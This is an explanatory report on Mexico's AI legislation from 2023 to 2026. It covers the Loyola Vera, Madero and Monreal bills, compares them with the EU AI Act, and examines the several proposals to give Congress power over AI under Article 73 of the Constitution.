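# Mexico's federal AI bills and the proposal to amend Article 73 of the Constitution

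## How Congress makes a law, and the first AI bills of 2023

Since 2023, members of Mexico's Congress have filed many bills to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Some have also proposed to amend Article 73 of the Constitution, which lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate. Mexico is a federation, and Article 124 reserves to the states every power that the Constitution does not expressly give to the federal authorities, so a national AI law needs a basis in Article 73. In 2023 that article did not mention AI, so legislators had to base the first bills on other subjects in the list.

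### From initiative to law

Congress consists of the Chamber of Deputies (Cámara de Diputados), with 500 members, and the Senate, with 128. Under Congress's organic law (Congreso General, 1999), each three-year term is one Legislature. The LXV Legislature sat from September 2021 to the end of August 2024.

A bill starts as an initiative (iniciativa). The president, any deputy or senator, a state congress, or a large enough group of citizens can file one. The chamber's presiding board refers it to a committee, sometimes asking a second committee for an opinion. The committee then approves, rewrites or rejects the text in a report (dictamen). Since the full chamber normally votes only on bills that have a report, a committee can stop a bill by not producing one. A bill that passes its first chamber goes through committee and a floor vote in the other, and returns to the first if the second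 changes it. Once both chambers agree, the president publishes the law in the official gazette or returns it with objections. Between ordinary sessions, the Permanent Commission, a smaller body of deputies and senators, receives new bills.

Two kinds of Mexican statute matter for AI. A federal law (ley federal) covers a subject that belongs to the federation alone. A general law (ley general), such as the science statute of May 2023, covers a shared subject. It divides responsibility among the federation, the states and the municipalities, and state congresses can legislate within its terms. A general law on AI would keep the states involved, while a federal law would leave them little role.

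An ordinary law needs a simple majority of the members present in each chamber, while a constitutional amendment needs two thirds. A majority of the state legislatures must then approve the amendment, which means 17 of 32, counting Mexico City's congress.

Committees also have deadlines. In the spring of 2024, when 20 proposals from the president were awaiting reports, the newspaper Reforma (2024) explained that the committees had 90 days and could ask for 90 more on the constitutional ones. The end of a legislature is a stricter limit. New committees used to inherit some of the old ones' backlog. The Science, Technology and Innovation Committee, for example, took over six draft reports and six bills from the previous legislature, according to its closing report, the Cámara de Diputados' *Informe Final* (2024). The deputies voted to end the practice on 12 December 2023, according to Diario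 Basta's *Diputados reforman reglamento interno* (2023). Under the new rule, which appears in the Cámara de Diputados' *Se reforman y derogan diversas disposiciones del Reglamento* (2023), a bill without a committee report when the legislature ends counts as rejected and goes to the archive. Its author, or anyone else with the right to file bills, can submit the same text again, but the process starts over.

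### The Loyola Vera bill

The first attempt at a national AI law came from the opposition. *Iniciativa con Proyecto de Decreto por el que se expide la Ley*, by Ignacio Loyola Vera, proposed a Law for the Ethical Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Loyola Vera was a deputy for the conservative National Action Party (PAN) and sat on the science committee. Published accounts disagree about when he filed the bill. The signed text is dated 23 May 2023, and the committee's closing report lists its presentation on 24 May and its publication in the parliamentary gazette on 29 May, but an academic article gives 30 March. This report uses 24 May because the signed text and the official register are consistent. Congress was in recess at the time, so the Permanent Commission received the bill.

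In a bulletin of 28 May, the Cámara de Diputados (2023) described a law of 19 articles in three chapters, and the text matches this description. The first chapter has two articles on purposes and definitions, the second has twelve on an ethics council, and the third has five, which contain all the rules on developing and using AI. Two transitional articles follow.

Loyola Vera's model was the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted in November 2021. He argued that Mexico had committed itself to regulate and then done nothing for almost two years. This somewhat overstates the obligation, since a UNESCO recommendation does not bind members as a treaty would. His complaint about domestic policy is better founded. The government presented an AI strategy in 2018, but the next administration's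 digital plans dropped any explicit mention of AI. According to an IBM survey he cites, 31% of companies in Mexico were using AI in 2022.

The bill's stated purposes include setting policy guidelines for the ethical use of AI and robotics, and rules for their use in government, commerce, finance and communications. The bill would also create a national statistical network to monitor that use, with the national statistics institute supplying the data.

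The definitions do little to support these purposes. Loyola Vera took his definition of AI from the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy, which defines it as the scientific discipline concerned with creating programs that perform operations comparable to those of the human mind. This describes a field of study, so a company could not tell from it whether the law covered its fraud-detection software. The bill also does not define the developers, suppliers or users who might owe duties.

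Article 17 requires all work on AI to respect ethics, human rights and a gender perspective, without discrimination. Article 18 forbids any public or private entity to misuse AI for "social manipulation", discrimination or violation of the rule of law. Loyola Vera praises UNESCO in his introduction for opposing social scoring and mass surveillance, but his articles ban neither.

The bill leaves the details to future Normas Oficiales Mexicanas, binding technical standards that federal ministries issue on matters such as product safety and labelling. Article 19 places the development, research and use of AI under these standards, and Article 15 requires everyone to comply with them. But the bill does not name the ministry that should write them, list the topics they must cover or set a deadline.

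Loyola Vera concludes that Congress already has the power to legislate on AI. He reasons that AI is an information technology because it uses algorithms and mathematical models to process large amounts of data. Article 6 of the Constitution obliges the state to guarantee access to information and communication technologies, and fraction XVII of Article 73 lets Congress legislate on them, along with broadcasting, telecommunications and the internet.

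The argument depends almost entirely on its premise. Article 6 creates a right of access but does not itself give Congress any power. Fraction XVII helps only if its wording on networks and connectivity also covers something like a program that decides who gets a loan. Some in Congress were not ready to rely on that reading, and by October senators were seeking to write the power explicitly into Article 73, according to MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023).

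### What the ethics council could have enforced

The bill's main provision would create the Mexican Council of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a decentralised public body with autonomy in its decisions. It would have 14 members serving four-year terms. The president of Mexico would appoint one. The national science conference, the public research system, civil society, business organisations and Congress would have two each, and the national science council (CONACYT), the human rights commission and the statistics institute one each. The members would elect a chair for two years. Part of the bill was already out of date when Loyola Vera filed it, because the science law of May 2023 had replaced CONACYT with a successor body about two weeks earlier.

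The council would advise on the official standards, promote the statistical network, set up a technical secretariat and report every year to the public and to the Chamber of Deputies. It would also watch for breaches of ethical protocols. Article 7 requires that breaches be disclosed to a "Mexican Council of Science, Technology and Innovation" for the appropriate sanctions, but the bill neither defines nor creates that body, and it contains no fines or other penalties.

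If a bank's credit model had rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, the council could have asked the bank for information under Article 15, which obliged public and private entities to supply it. The bank would have faced no penalty for refusing. If it cooperated and the council found discrimination contrary to Article 18, the file would have gone to a recipient that might not exist, with no scale of sanctions to apply. Mexican courts require a statute to define an administrative offence and its penalty before an authority can punish anyone, so the phrase "appropriate sanctions" would not have been enough on its own. The council could still have criticised the bank in its annual report, and the applicants could have used existing laws on discrimination and personal data. Real enforcement would have had to wait for an official standard, because the general legislation on standards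 has its own inspections and fines.

Legal scholars also found the bill thin, though their analysis should be read with some care. Mendoza Becerril and Silva López (2024), in *Análisis de la propuesta de la Ley para la Regulación Ética*, compared it with UNESCO's recommendation and other international texts. They welcomed its emphasis on human rights and non-discrimination. They objected mainly that it states general ethical principles without showing how to apply them in particular sectors. They also criticised it for giving too little detail on the council's structure, powers and funding, for lacking clear mechanisms for supervision and civil society participation, and for not addressing autonomous AI or malicious use.

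However, the text they describe does not quite match the filed bill. They report a ban on social scoring in Article 8 and penalties in Articles 16 and 17, ranging from fines to the closure of establishments. In the signed bill, Article 8 covers the council's annual report, Article 16 covers existing rights and Article 17 covers principles. The earlier filing date they give suggests they may have worked from a previous draft. The objections about vague principles, funding and supervision apply even more strongly to the filed version, because it lacks the penalties they describe. The complaint about the council's structure is only partly right, because Article 3 does list the seats. Civil society gets two of them, but the bill does not specify who would choose the occupants.

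### How the bill lapsed

The bill went to the science committee, with the budget committee to give an opinion, and for a few months it seemed to advance. In July 2023 the science committee's chair, Javier López Casarín of the Green Party (PVEM), an ally of the governing party Morena, announced working sessions on generative AI and the legal framework it required (Cámara de Diputados, 2023). In October he and Loyola Vera held a forum on regulating AI, where López Casarín said that work on a committee report on the bill was under way, the Cámara de Diputados (2023) reported on 24 October.

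Participants in the forum disagreed about what the law should do. Senator Alejandra Lagunes, also of the PVEM, wanted universal connectivity, education and digital inclusion to come before regulation. David Morales González, of the National Autonomous University, called for urgent legislation on the use of AI but not on its development, whereas Loyola Vera's bill covers both. Hugo Rodríguez Reséndiz, an engineering professor from Querétaro, preferred an adaptable law to a punitive one. The lawyer Kiyoshi Tsuru urged the deputies to make a thorough comparison with foreign bills and then act at once.

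No committee report followed. The Cámara de Diputados' *Primer Informe del Tercer Año Legislativo* (2024) lists the committee's work from September 2023 to February 2024. The list includes only one report on a bill, which updates a ministry's name in the law on genetically modified organisms. The committee also gave an opinion on a separate proposal about AI in health care. In January 2024 its board asked for more time on a bill by Jaime Bueno Zertuche, of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), to create a Mexican agency for AI development.

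When the committee closed its records on 31 July 2024, it still listed the Loyola Vera bill as pending. Of the 29 bills referred to it alone during the legislature, nine were unfinished, and six of those nine dealt with AI. Members of five parties, including Morena, had introduced them, so hostility to the opposition does not explain the outcome well. Some had arrived only in the last months, but Loyola Vera's had been pending for more than a year. The legislature ended on 31 August, and the bill lapsed under the rule of December 2023 because the committee had not issued a report on it.

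### The Madero bill

Meanwhile, a more concrete proposal reached the Senate. On 27 November 2023, Gustavo Madero Muñoz, a senator in the small Grupo Plural, signed a 22-article bill to regulate the use of AI. The bill defined AI by its outputs (content, predictions, recommendations or decisions) and banned five practices. Three of these closely follow the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act: harmful subliminal techniques, the exploitation of age or disability, and real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for finding victims and suspects and for national security. The other two are discriminatory systems and the use of AI to pass off altered images, sound or data as real. Providers would have to tell users when AI had contributed to a result and which sources it had drawn on. The bill did not sort systems into risk classes, which the next major bill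 introduced.

Unlike Loyola Vera, Madero named an enforcer and set fines. The enforcer was the National Copyright Institute, an odd choice to judge facial recognition by the police, and it could act only when an interested party complained. Fines would run from 100 to 2,000 units of the index that Mexican law uses for penalties, or about 10,000 to 207,000 pesos at 2023 values. Even the maximum, roughly US$12,000, would be a minor expense for a large technology company. The bill cites two different constitutional bases. Its opening invokes fraction X of Article 73, which covers commerce among other subjects, while its explanatory section relies on fraction XXXI, Congress's power to pass laws needed to carry out powers granted elsewhere. Commerce could plausibly support rules on selling AI, but it is a weak basis for rules on how the police use it, and Madero did not explain the link. The bill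 never became law, and there is no known committee report on it. The Chamber's rule on unfinished bills does not determine its formal status after August 2024, because the Senate has its own regulations.

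## Ricardo Monreal's 2024 bill and what it took from the EU AI Act

Three months after Madero signed his bill, Ricardo Monreal, a senator from the governing party, Morena, filed a more ambitious one, the Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence (Ley Federal que Regula la Inteligencia Artificial). It would have sorted AI systems by risk, much as the European Union was about to do. It would also have made companies get a regulator's permission before offering AI in Mexico, which the EU AI Act does not generally require.

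Sources disagree about when the bill was filed. *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico*, a note by the law firm Basham (Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues, 2024), gives 27 February 2024. *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including prohibition of goods and services*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database (2024), gives 28 February. *Mexico*, a guide from another law firm (García Giorgana, Careaga and colleagues, 2024), gives 2 April. Basham published its summary on 5 March, so the bill was public before April. The April date may record a further step in the Senate.

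### Whom the bill would have covered

According to Athié Cervantes and colleagues, the bill would have covered providers abroad if they offered services in Mexico or if people in Mexico used the information their systems generated. FairNow's *Overview* (2024), a page by a company that sells AI compliance software, adds that the bill would have applied to developers and users as well as providers.

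The bill's definition of AI was also broad. García Giorgana and colleagues quote it as covering systems that use information technologies to create computer programs capable of "calculations, operations, research or reasoning" comparable to those of the human mind. This is closer to the dictionary entry that Loyola Vera had used a year earlier, although they call it very similar to the European definition. The EU Act defines AI by how a system works, requiring that it operate with some autonomy and infer from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Monreal's definition depends on whether a program does something a mind can do, including calculation. Read literally, it could have covered a payroll program, which calculates wages as a clerk once did by hand.

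### Risk classes and permission from the IFT

The bill had three risk classes: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a system posed an unacceptable risk if it could cause people severe physical or psychological harm, or if it used biometric identification without consent. The bill would have prohibited anyone from selling, distributing or using such a system.

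The harm test is hard to apply as written. Driver-assistance software can cause severe physical harm when it fails, yet nobody proposed to ban it. The regulator would have had to decide how likely the harm must be and whether safeguards could exempt a system from the ban.

FairNow describes the duties for the other classes but doesn't say which systems belong in each. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to carry out a thorough assessment, ensure human oversight and obtain approval before launch. Low-risk systems would have faced basic monitoring and transparency requirements. Every provider would have had to monitor its systems after release and tell people when they were interacting with AI.

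The bill would have put the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), which regulated telephone, internet and broadcasting companies, in charge. A new National Artificial Intelligence Commission, made up of scientists, would have advised it. Unlike Loyola Vera's ethics council, the commission would have worked alongside a regulator that could impose penalties.

Accounts of the permission rule conflict. FairNow says that only high-risk systems needed prior approval. Athié Cervantes and colleagues say that anyone offering an AI system in Mexico needed it, even for free, and they mention no exemption for low-risk systems. Their account deserves more weight because they are Mexican lawyers describing a specific clause, while FairNow's page is general and cites unnamed "reports" for the size of the fines. Their account also fits Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial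 Intelligence including authorisation requirement for AI systems* (2024), which describes a requirement on developers or providers without limiting it to one class of system. If the lawyers are right, the bill's broad definition of AI is a serious problem, because the IFT would have had to approve a huge range of ordinary software.

Penalties would have started with warnings and could have included suspension of a system, according to FairNow. Fines could have reached 10% of the offender's annual income, far more than Madero's bill allowed. Monreal may have taken the figure from the telecommunications law then in force, which set the same maximum for companies that provided services without a concession or authorisation.

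The bill also dealt with copyright. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including copyright protection regulation* (2024) describes three relevant articles. Article 18 required anyone registering a work to state whether AI had generated all or part of it. Article 21 required developers of systems that use large language models to obtain the rights holders' consent and sign an agreement with them before training a model on other people's data. Under Article 22, a developer that could not reach agreement within 90 days could ask the IFT to intervene. The IFT then had 120 days to decide, taking account of international best practice.

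This procedure resembles the one the IFT used when telephone companies could not agree on the terms for connecting their networks. But only a few companies negotiate in telecommunications, while a language model learns from text by millions of authors, many of whom the developer cannot identify. Unless publishers and collecting societies negotiated for large groups of authors, the IFT could have settled only a small fraction of the possible disputes.

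### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Commission presented its draft in April 2021, and negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The European Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to Plaza de Armas' *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el mundo*. Monreal filed his bill about two weeks before the vote, when a nearly final European text was already public.

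Summaries of the EU Act usually describe four levels of risk. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, a leaflet by the public affairs consultancy Boutique Asuntos Públicos (2024), gives examples of each. Unacceptable practices include manipulating people's behaviour, social scoring (rating people by their conduct) and real-time remote biometric identification. High-risk systems include those that profile individuals or help run critical infrastructure. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, have transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, are largely unregulated. The Act also lists recruitment as a high-risk use. As adopted, it applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

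García Giorgana and colleagues call Monreal's bill a shorter version of the EU AI Act. That description is fair for the bill's scope and risk classes, but less fair for how it would have controlled AI.

| Subject | Monreal bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign providers | Applies if they offer services in Mexico or people there use the output | Applies on much the same terms |
| Risk classes | Unacceptable, high, low | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal |
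| Prohibitions | Systems capable of severe harm; biometric identification without consent | A list of specific practices, some with exceptions |
| Before launch | Permission from the IFT | For high-risk systems, a conformity assessment, usually by the provider |
| Training data | Consent from rights holders and an agreement with them | A copyright policy that respects opt-outs, and a public summary of the training content |
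| General-purpose models | Copyright rule for language models | Documentation duties, and stricter ones for the most powerful models |
| Highest fine | 10% of annual income | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |

The main change is that Monreal's bill required the authority's approval before launch. Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk system must check it against the legal requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does this itself. It prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in a public database. An outside body is involved for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. National authorities can later inspect the system, order changes or impose fines, but the provider does not need a licence from them to launch.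 The approval requirement may owe something to Chile's AI bill, which Athié Cervantes and colleagues name, alongside the European text, as a major inspiration.

The two texts also define their bans differently. The EU Act bans particular uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as searching for a missing person. Monreal's biometric ban depended on consent, so a shop could have scanned the faces of customers who agreed, but police could hardly have got consent from everyone in a crowd. Digital Policy Alert mentions no exception for the police. Without one, the bill would have been stricter on them than EU law, though a company could have avoided the ban by putting a consent clause in its terms of service.

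The largest omission is general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which other companies adapt for many purposes. The EU Act requires developers of these models to document them and to give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Monreal's copyright articles would have covered language models, but neither Athié Cervantes and colleagues nor FairNow describes comparable safety duties for them. The bill mainly regulated the finished system, so a company selling a specialised product could have been responsible for faults in a model that someone else built.

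### How the bill would have treated a foreign hiring program

Suppose a Canadian company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and a supermarket chain in Monterrey wants to use it. The software would have met the bill's definition of AI because it compares candidates as a recruiter would. The bill would have covered the Canadian company because it offers a service in Mexico and the chain would use the rankings there. It would also have covered the chain, as a user.

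The company would then have had to determine the program's risk class. A program that only processes written applications does not identify anyone biometrically and is unlikely to cause severe physical or psychological harm. The bill would have banned it if it also matched faces in video interviews without the candidates' consent. Otherwise, it would probably have been classed as high risk, assuming the IFT followed the European list.

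Next, the company would have assessed the program, for instance by testing whether it ranked women below men with the same experience. It would have arranged for a person at the supermarket chain to review the rankings and applied to the IFT for authorisation. The chain would have had to wait for the IFT's decision, whereas in the EU the company could start selling the program once it had completed its own assessment and paperwork.

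If the company had trained a language model for the program on other people's writing, it would also have needed agreements with the rights holders. A dispute that used both of the bill's time limits would have lasted 210 days. After launch, the company would have had to keep monitoring the program and tell applicants that they were dealing with AI.

Under Monreal's bill, selling an AI system without permission could have led to suspension and a fine of up to 10% of annual income, or €100 million for a company with an income of €1 billion. The EU Act's maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company would risk a fine of up to €30 million.

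### Arguments over the bill

Athié Cervantes and colleagues warned that a system of authorisations and fines could significantly affect the development and sale of AI in Mexico. They did not estimate the cost, but the concern is reasonable. Boutique Asuntos Públicos noted that critics had already attacked the lighter European system for the expense it imposes on start-ups. A Mexican start-up would have had similar costs and could not have earned anything from its product until the IFT reached a decision.

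The argument for prior approval is that enforcement after a system is in use often comes too late. People rejected by a hiring program seldom know that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased, so they have no reason to complain. Madero's bill depended on complaints and would have missed such cases. Under the European alternative, a company judges its own product. These are good reasons to require permission for hiring or credit software, but not for a free photo filter. A narrower definition of AI and an exemption for low-risk systems would have answered much of the objection.

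There were also doubts about whether any Mexican authority could do the job. García Giorgana and colleagues write that monitoring AI takes specialised knowledge and resources that regulators may lack, and that most developers are abroad, so even delivering a legal notice requires another country's help. The EU Act addresses this by making foreign providers of high-risk systems appoint a representative in the Union. Athié Cervantes and colleagues report no such duty in Monreal's bill. The IFT would probably have done best to act against the Mexican customer, which in the example is the supermarket chain.

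According to the same guide by García Giorgana and colleagues, people saw the institute as the natural regulator for AI because of its technical knowledge, which helps to explain why Monreal chose it. Its board had also received recommendations on AI in an IFT document that covered UNESCO's draft text on AI ethics and international technical standards. But the institute's expertise was in networks and radio spectrum, and Article 28 of the Constitution gave it a mandate over telecommunications and broadcasting. Neither had much to do with questions such as whether a program treats job applicants fairly. The choice also raised Loyola Vera's earlier question of whether fraction XVII of Article 73 covers AI.

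Digital-rights groups worried instead about the government's own use of AI. R3D, a Mexican organisation that defends human rights online, raised problems with the state's AI tools in a submission to a special rapporteur on freedom of expression. The submission was not a response to Monreal's bill, but the bill can be assessed against the problems it raised. A ban on biometric identification without consent would have partly addressed such concerns if it applied to public bodies and the IFT was willing to enforce it against the police.

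Monreal argued that regulation was urgent. At a press conference in Nuevo León reported by Vocero, he listed AI with cybersecurity, digital platforms and robotics as challenges that had already arrived and that Congress had to regulate. His bill covered AI as a whole. García Giorgana and colleagues counted more than 35 AI bills by August 2024, most of which dealt with side issues such as crimes.

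### The end of the bill and of its regulator

The Senate did not debate the bill. García Giorgana and colleagues attribute this to the presidential election of 2 June 2024. There is no known committee report, and the LXV Legislature ended on 31 August. Boutique Asuntos Públicos lists the bill among five prominent AI bills of that legislature, none of which became law.

Monreal moved to the Chamber of Deputies in September 2024 as Morena's leader there, and later proposed a constitutional amendment on AI. Before proposing it, he helped to remove the IFT, the regulator on which his bill depended. The government wanted to abolish seven autonomous bodies, including the IFT and the competition commission. In November, according to a Cámara de Diputados (2024) press summary, Monreal defended replacing those two, arguing that they had served their purpose and were "exhausted". He said a decentralised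 body with technical independence, its own legal personality and its own assets would take over. This was meant to satisfy Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, which requires an impartial telecommunications regulator.

The official gazette published the reform, which amended Article 28, on 20 December 2024. Access Now's *Principios de libertad de expresión y derechos humanos como marco para evaluar* (2025) already refers to the IFT in the past tense, but the institute kept working while Congress wrote a new telecommunications law. In April 2025, commenting on the president's telecommunications bill, the journalist Leonardo Curzio reported that Monreal had said Congress had to act because the reform had left the IFT's powers unsettled (Curzio, 2025).

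That bill proposed to give many of the powers to the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency, a federal government department. Universidad La Salle's *Comentarios a la iniciativa de ley en materia de telecomunicaciones y radiodifusión* called this a serious mistake, because the Constitution had expressly allowed the IFT to issue general rules and the December 2024 reform removed that authority. Congress changed the plan before passing the law in July 2025. The agency now sets policy, and a new Telecommunications Regulatory Commission within it regulates the industry. The commission took over from the IFT in October 2025.

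Reviving Monreal's bill would therefore take more than replacing the IFT's name. The IFT was independent of the president, while the new commission sits inside an agency that answers to her. That difference matters more for facial recognition bought by the federal police than for a Canadian hiring program, because one part of the government would be deciding whether another could use the technology. Later drafts, including one from April 2025 that Morrison Foerster describes, kept the risk classes but needed a different regulator, either existing or new.

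## The proposal to amend Article 73

Monreal's 2024 bill, like Loyola Vera's, assumed that Congress had the power to legislate on AI, although the Constitution does not mention AI. In February 2025, Monreal, by then the leader of Morena's deputies, proposed adding AI to fraction XVII of Article 73 to remove any doubt about this power. At least ten versions of the amendment have appeared since 2023, some before Monreal's and some after, with sponsors from every party in Congress. As of 5 December 2026, there is no known vote on any of them in either chamber.

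### The versions from 2023 to 2026

Four senators made the first attempt to amend Article 73 in autumn 2023: Eduardo Ramírez Aguilar (Morena), Xóchitl Gálvez (PAN), Beatriz Paredes (PRI) and Emilio Álvarez Icaza (Grupo Plural). They wanted to give Congress power over AI, cybersecurity and "neurorights", which protect a person's brain activity and mental privacy from technology. According to MVS Noticias, they cited American research suggesting that AI could affect jobs at every pay level, especially the best paid, and warned that cybercrime was spreading. Later versions dropped cybersecurity and neurorights and dealt with AI alone or with "emerging technologies".

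| Date | Sponsor | Change to Article 73 | Law to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Velázquez Flores (PRD) | Power to pass AI laws that set the bases for federation, states and municipalities | The wording itself describes a shared law |
| 11 February 2025 | Sanmiguel (PAN) | Adds AI to fraction XVII | None required |
| 19 February 2025 | Monreal (Morena) | Adds AI to fraction XVII | General law within 180 days |
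| 29 April 2025, refiled 20 November | Moya and Döring (PAN) | Adds AI to fraction XVII | Any laws needed, within 180 days |
| 23 July 2025 | Reyes de la Torre (MC) | New, separate fraction on AI | General law within 180 days |
| 6 August 2025 | Ávila Villegas (PVEM) and deputies of four other parties | Adds "development and use" of AI to fraction XVII; changes eight other articles | Legal changes within a year |
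| 26 November 2025 | Ortega Pacheco (MC) | Adds AI to fraction XVII | General law within 180 days |
| 7 January 2026 | García Romero (Morena) | New fraction on the training of private AI models | General law within 90 days |
| August 2026 | Jiménez (Morena) | Adds "use and implementation" of AI systems to fraction XVII | General law, after consulting state congresses |

Most of the bills that would add AI to fraction XVII differ very little. Monreal put AI between information technologies and broadcasting, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis Técnico Preliminar* (2025) of his bill. Moya and Döring put it after the internet (Cámara de Diputados, 2025) and kept the same wording when they refiled seven months later (Cámara de Diputados, 2025). Ortega Pacheco's clause is identical to Monreal's. The Cámara de Diputados' analysis of her bill mistakenly also lists AI in the column for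 the current text, which could lead a reader to think the amendment had already passed.

Ávila Villegas's version is by far the broadest. According to the Cámara de Diputados analysis of it, it would add AI to the technologies to which the state guarantees access under Article 6, forbid discrimination arising from AI, and let the police use AI to prevent and investigate crime, provided they respect human rights. It would also put a definition of AI in the Constitution, close to the one in the EU AI Act. This is a doubtful choice, because Mexico would need another constitutional amendment to revise the definition, whereas the EU can revise its own through ordinary legislation.

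García Romero's version is the narrowest. It would let Congress regulate the "training systems" that private developers use for models that supply digital information to the government and the public (Cámara de Diputados, 2026). That would cover a chatbot, but probably not a bank's internal credit model or software that the government builds for itself. Such a narrow express power might even weaken Congress's position, because a company could argue that the Constitution had left all other AI outside federal control.

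### What each wording would leave to the states

Fraction XVII lists federal subjects, such as telecommunications and the postal service. On an ordinary reading, adding AI to the list would make AI a federal subject too. States could still pass criminal laws against harmful acts committed with AI, but they would lose any claim to set rules for the technology itself.

Velázquez Flores proposed sharing authority over AI among levels of government. The Cámara de Diputados' *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes* (2024) quotes a clause that names the federation, the states, the municipalities and the boroughs of Mexico City, each acting within its own powers. The quotation ends before stating what they would do, but the clause is structured like a general law. The bill went to the Constitutional Points Committee three months before the LXV Legislature ended, and it lapsed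 with no known committee report.

Monreal's version combines the two approaches by adding AI to a federal list while ordering Congress, in a transitory article, to pass a general law rather than a federal one. Ortega Pacheco does the same, and so does Jiménez, whose bill would change fraction XVII and lead to a general law, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026). Sanmiguel, Moya and Döring avoid this conflict by not requiring a general law.

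The Constitution already contains clearer models, such as fraction XXIX-Z of Article 73, on civic justice, which empowers Congress to issue "the general law" setting principles for the different levels of government within their respective powers. Reyes de la Torre followed this model only in part. Her separate fraction, set out in the Cámara de Diputados analysis, provides for laws that establish the "bases" for developing, using and regulating AI, but it does not mention the states. She too relies on a transitory article to require a general law.

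A court might accept that solution, since a transitory article in a constitutional amendment binds Congress. But the article would not specify which tasks belonged to the states. A later Congress could write a general law that gave them almost none, and a state that objected would have little in the text to rely on.

### Does Congress already have the power?

Some lawyers think the amendment is unnecessary. A column in the magazine *Proceso*, reposted as Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026), argues that Congress can already pass a federal AI law.

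One argument, which Loyola Vera also used, is that AI is an information technology. Fraction XVII has covered information and communication technologies since a 2013 reform, and the column considers it irrelevant that nobody had generative AI in mind then. Congress's power over commerce covers online shopping, even though that power is much older. The column supports this argument with thesis P./J. 61/2000, in which the Supreme Court allowed a historical and progressive reading of the Constitution.

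That thesis gives the column's reading some support. When the wording of a constitutional provision is obscure or insufficient, it lets judges consider conditions at the time they apply the provision as well as at the time of its adoption. It does not deal with AI or the scope of fraction XVII. The column's reading is still reasonable, because "information technologies" ordinarily includes software. However, the other items in the fraction are mostly networks and services that carry messages, and the 2013 reform was mainly about telecommunications. Both readings remain open until the Court rules on an AI law.

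The column next argues that no state can sensibly regulate a system that answers users in Mérida and Paris at the same time. Thirty-two sets of definitions, authorities and penalties would impose conflicting duties on developers, and even the European Union, with 27 member countries, chose a single regulation. This is a good argument for national rules, but given Article 124, it does not show that Congress has the power to make them.

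Finally, the column argues that a general law can divide power over a subject between the federation and the states only if the Constitution already makes that subject a shared one. It cites thesis P. VII/2007, which interprets Article 133, on the supremacy of federal law. The thesis describes general laws as an exception to Article 124 and traces them to constitutional clauses that oblige Congress to issue them. Its number shows that it is an isolated thesis, so it guides other courts but does not bind them, unlike P./J. 61/2000, which is binding. The thesis supports the column's claim that Congress cannot make a subject shared by passing an ordinary statute. However, it does not prevent a constitutional amendment from doing so, and a transitory article like Monreal's could count as the clause the thesis requires.

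Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, argues instead from Article 124 that the states can claim room to legislate on AI within their own powers, because Article 73 does not expressly mention it. She shares the column's concern about incompatible local rules but concludes that Mexico needs a general law based on cooperation between the levels of government. By her reasoning, such a law would first require an amendment, and only adding two words to fraction XVII would not achieve the cooperation she wants.

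Sanmiguel Sánchez (2025), in *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto*, took a more practical view. She wrote that the previous legislature had argued over whether Congress had the power to legislate on AI. She did not claim that it lacked the power, but thought it better to dispel any doubt before building a regulatory system. Practice Source's *New Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Mexico*, a commentary by two advisers at a law firm, explains that an AI law would be easier to challenge in court without a clear grant of authority. A company facing a fine of 10% of its income under a law like Monreal's 2024 bill would have had a strong incentive to bring such a challenge.

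The choice between a federal and a general law matters most for the states' own use of AI. Congress can already regulate much private AI, such as a biased hiring program, through its powers over commerce, financial services and labour, without relying entirely on fraction XVII. A federal law based on the power over information technologies might regulate a company that sells facial recognition to a state prosecutor, but it would have a weaker legal basis for regulating when the prosecutor uses it. A general law could set national limits and leave each state to supervise its own agencies. The column's proposed federal law, with risk levels and rights against automated decisions, would leave a gap in the regulation of state agencies unless the courts read fraction XVII very broadly.

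Legislators have not followed either theory consistently. In April 2025, Jiménez and other Morena deputies filed a bill for a federal AI law without waiting for an amendment (Gaceta Parlamentaria, 2025). Two PRI deputies went further with a bill for a general law, received on 17 June 2026 (Gaceta Parlamentaria, 2026). If P. VII/2007 is right, the PRI bill had the weaker basis, because no clause of the Constitution required a general law on AI.

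### Jiménez's evidence

Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena's group in the Chamber, presented her amendment to the Permanent Commission in early August 2026. Her main argument was that the states had begun to act. Navarrete Lezama (2026) reports in *Proponen facultar a Congreso para legislar en materia de IA* that she listed seven states that had legislated on AI and synthetic content since 2024: Sinaloa, the State of Mexico, Querétaro, Michoacán, Oaxaca, Jalisco and San Luis Potosí. She warned that without a federal power to legislate on AI, Mexico was heading for 32 parallel regimes.

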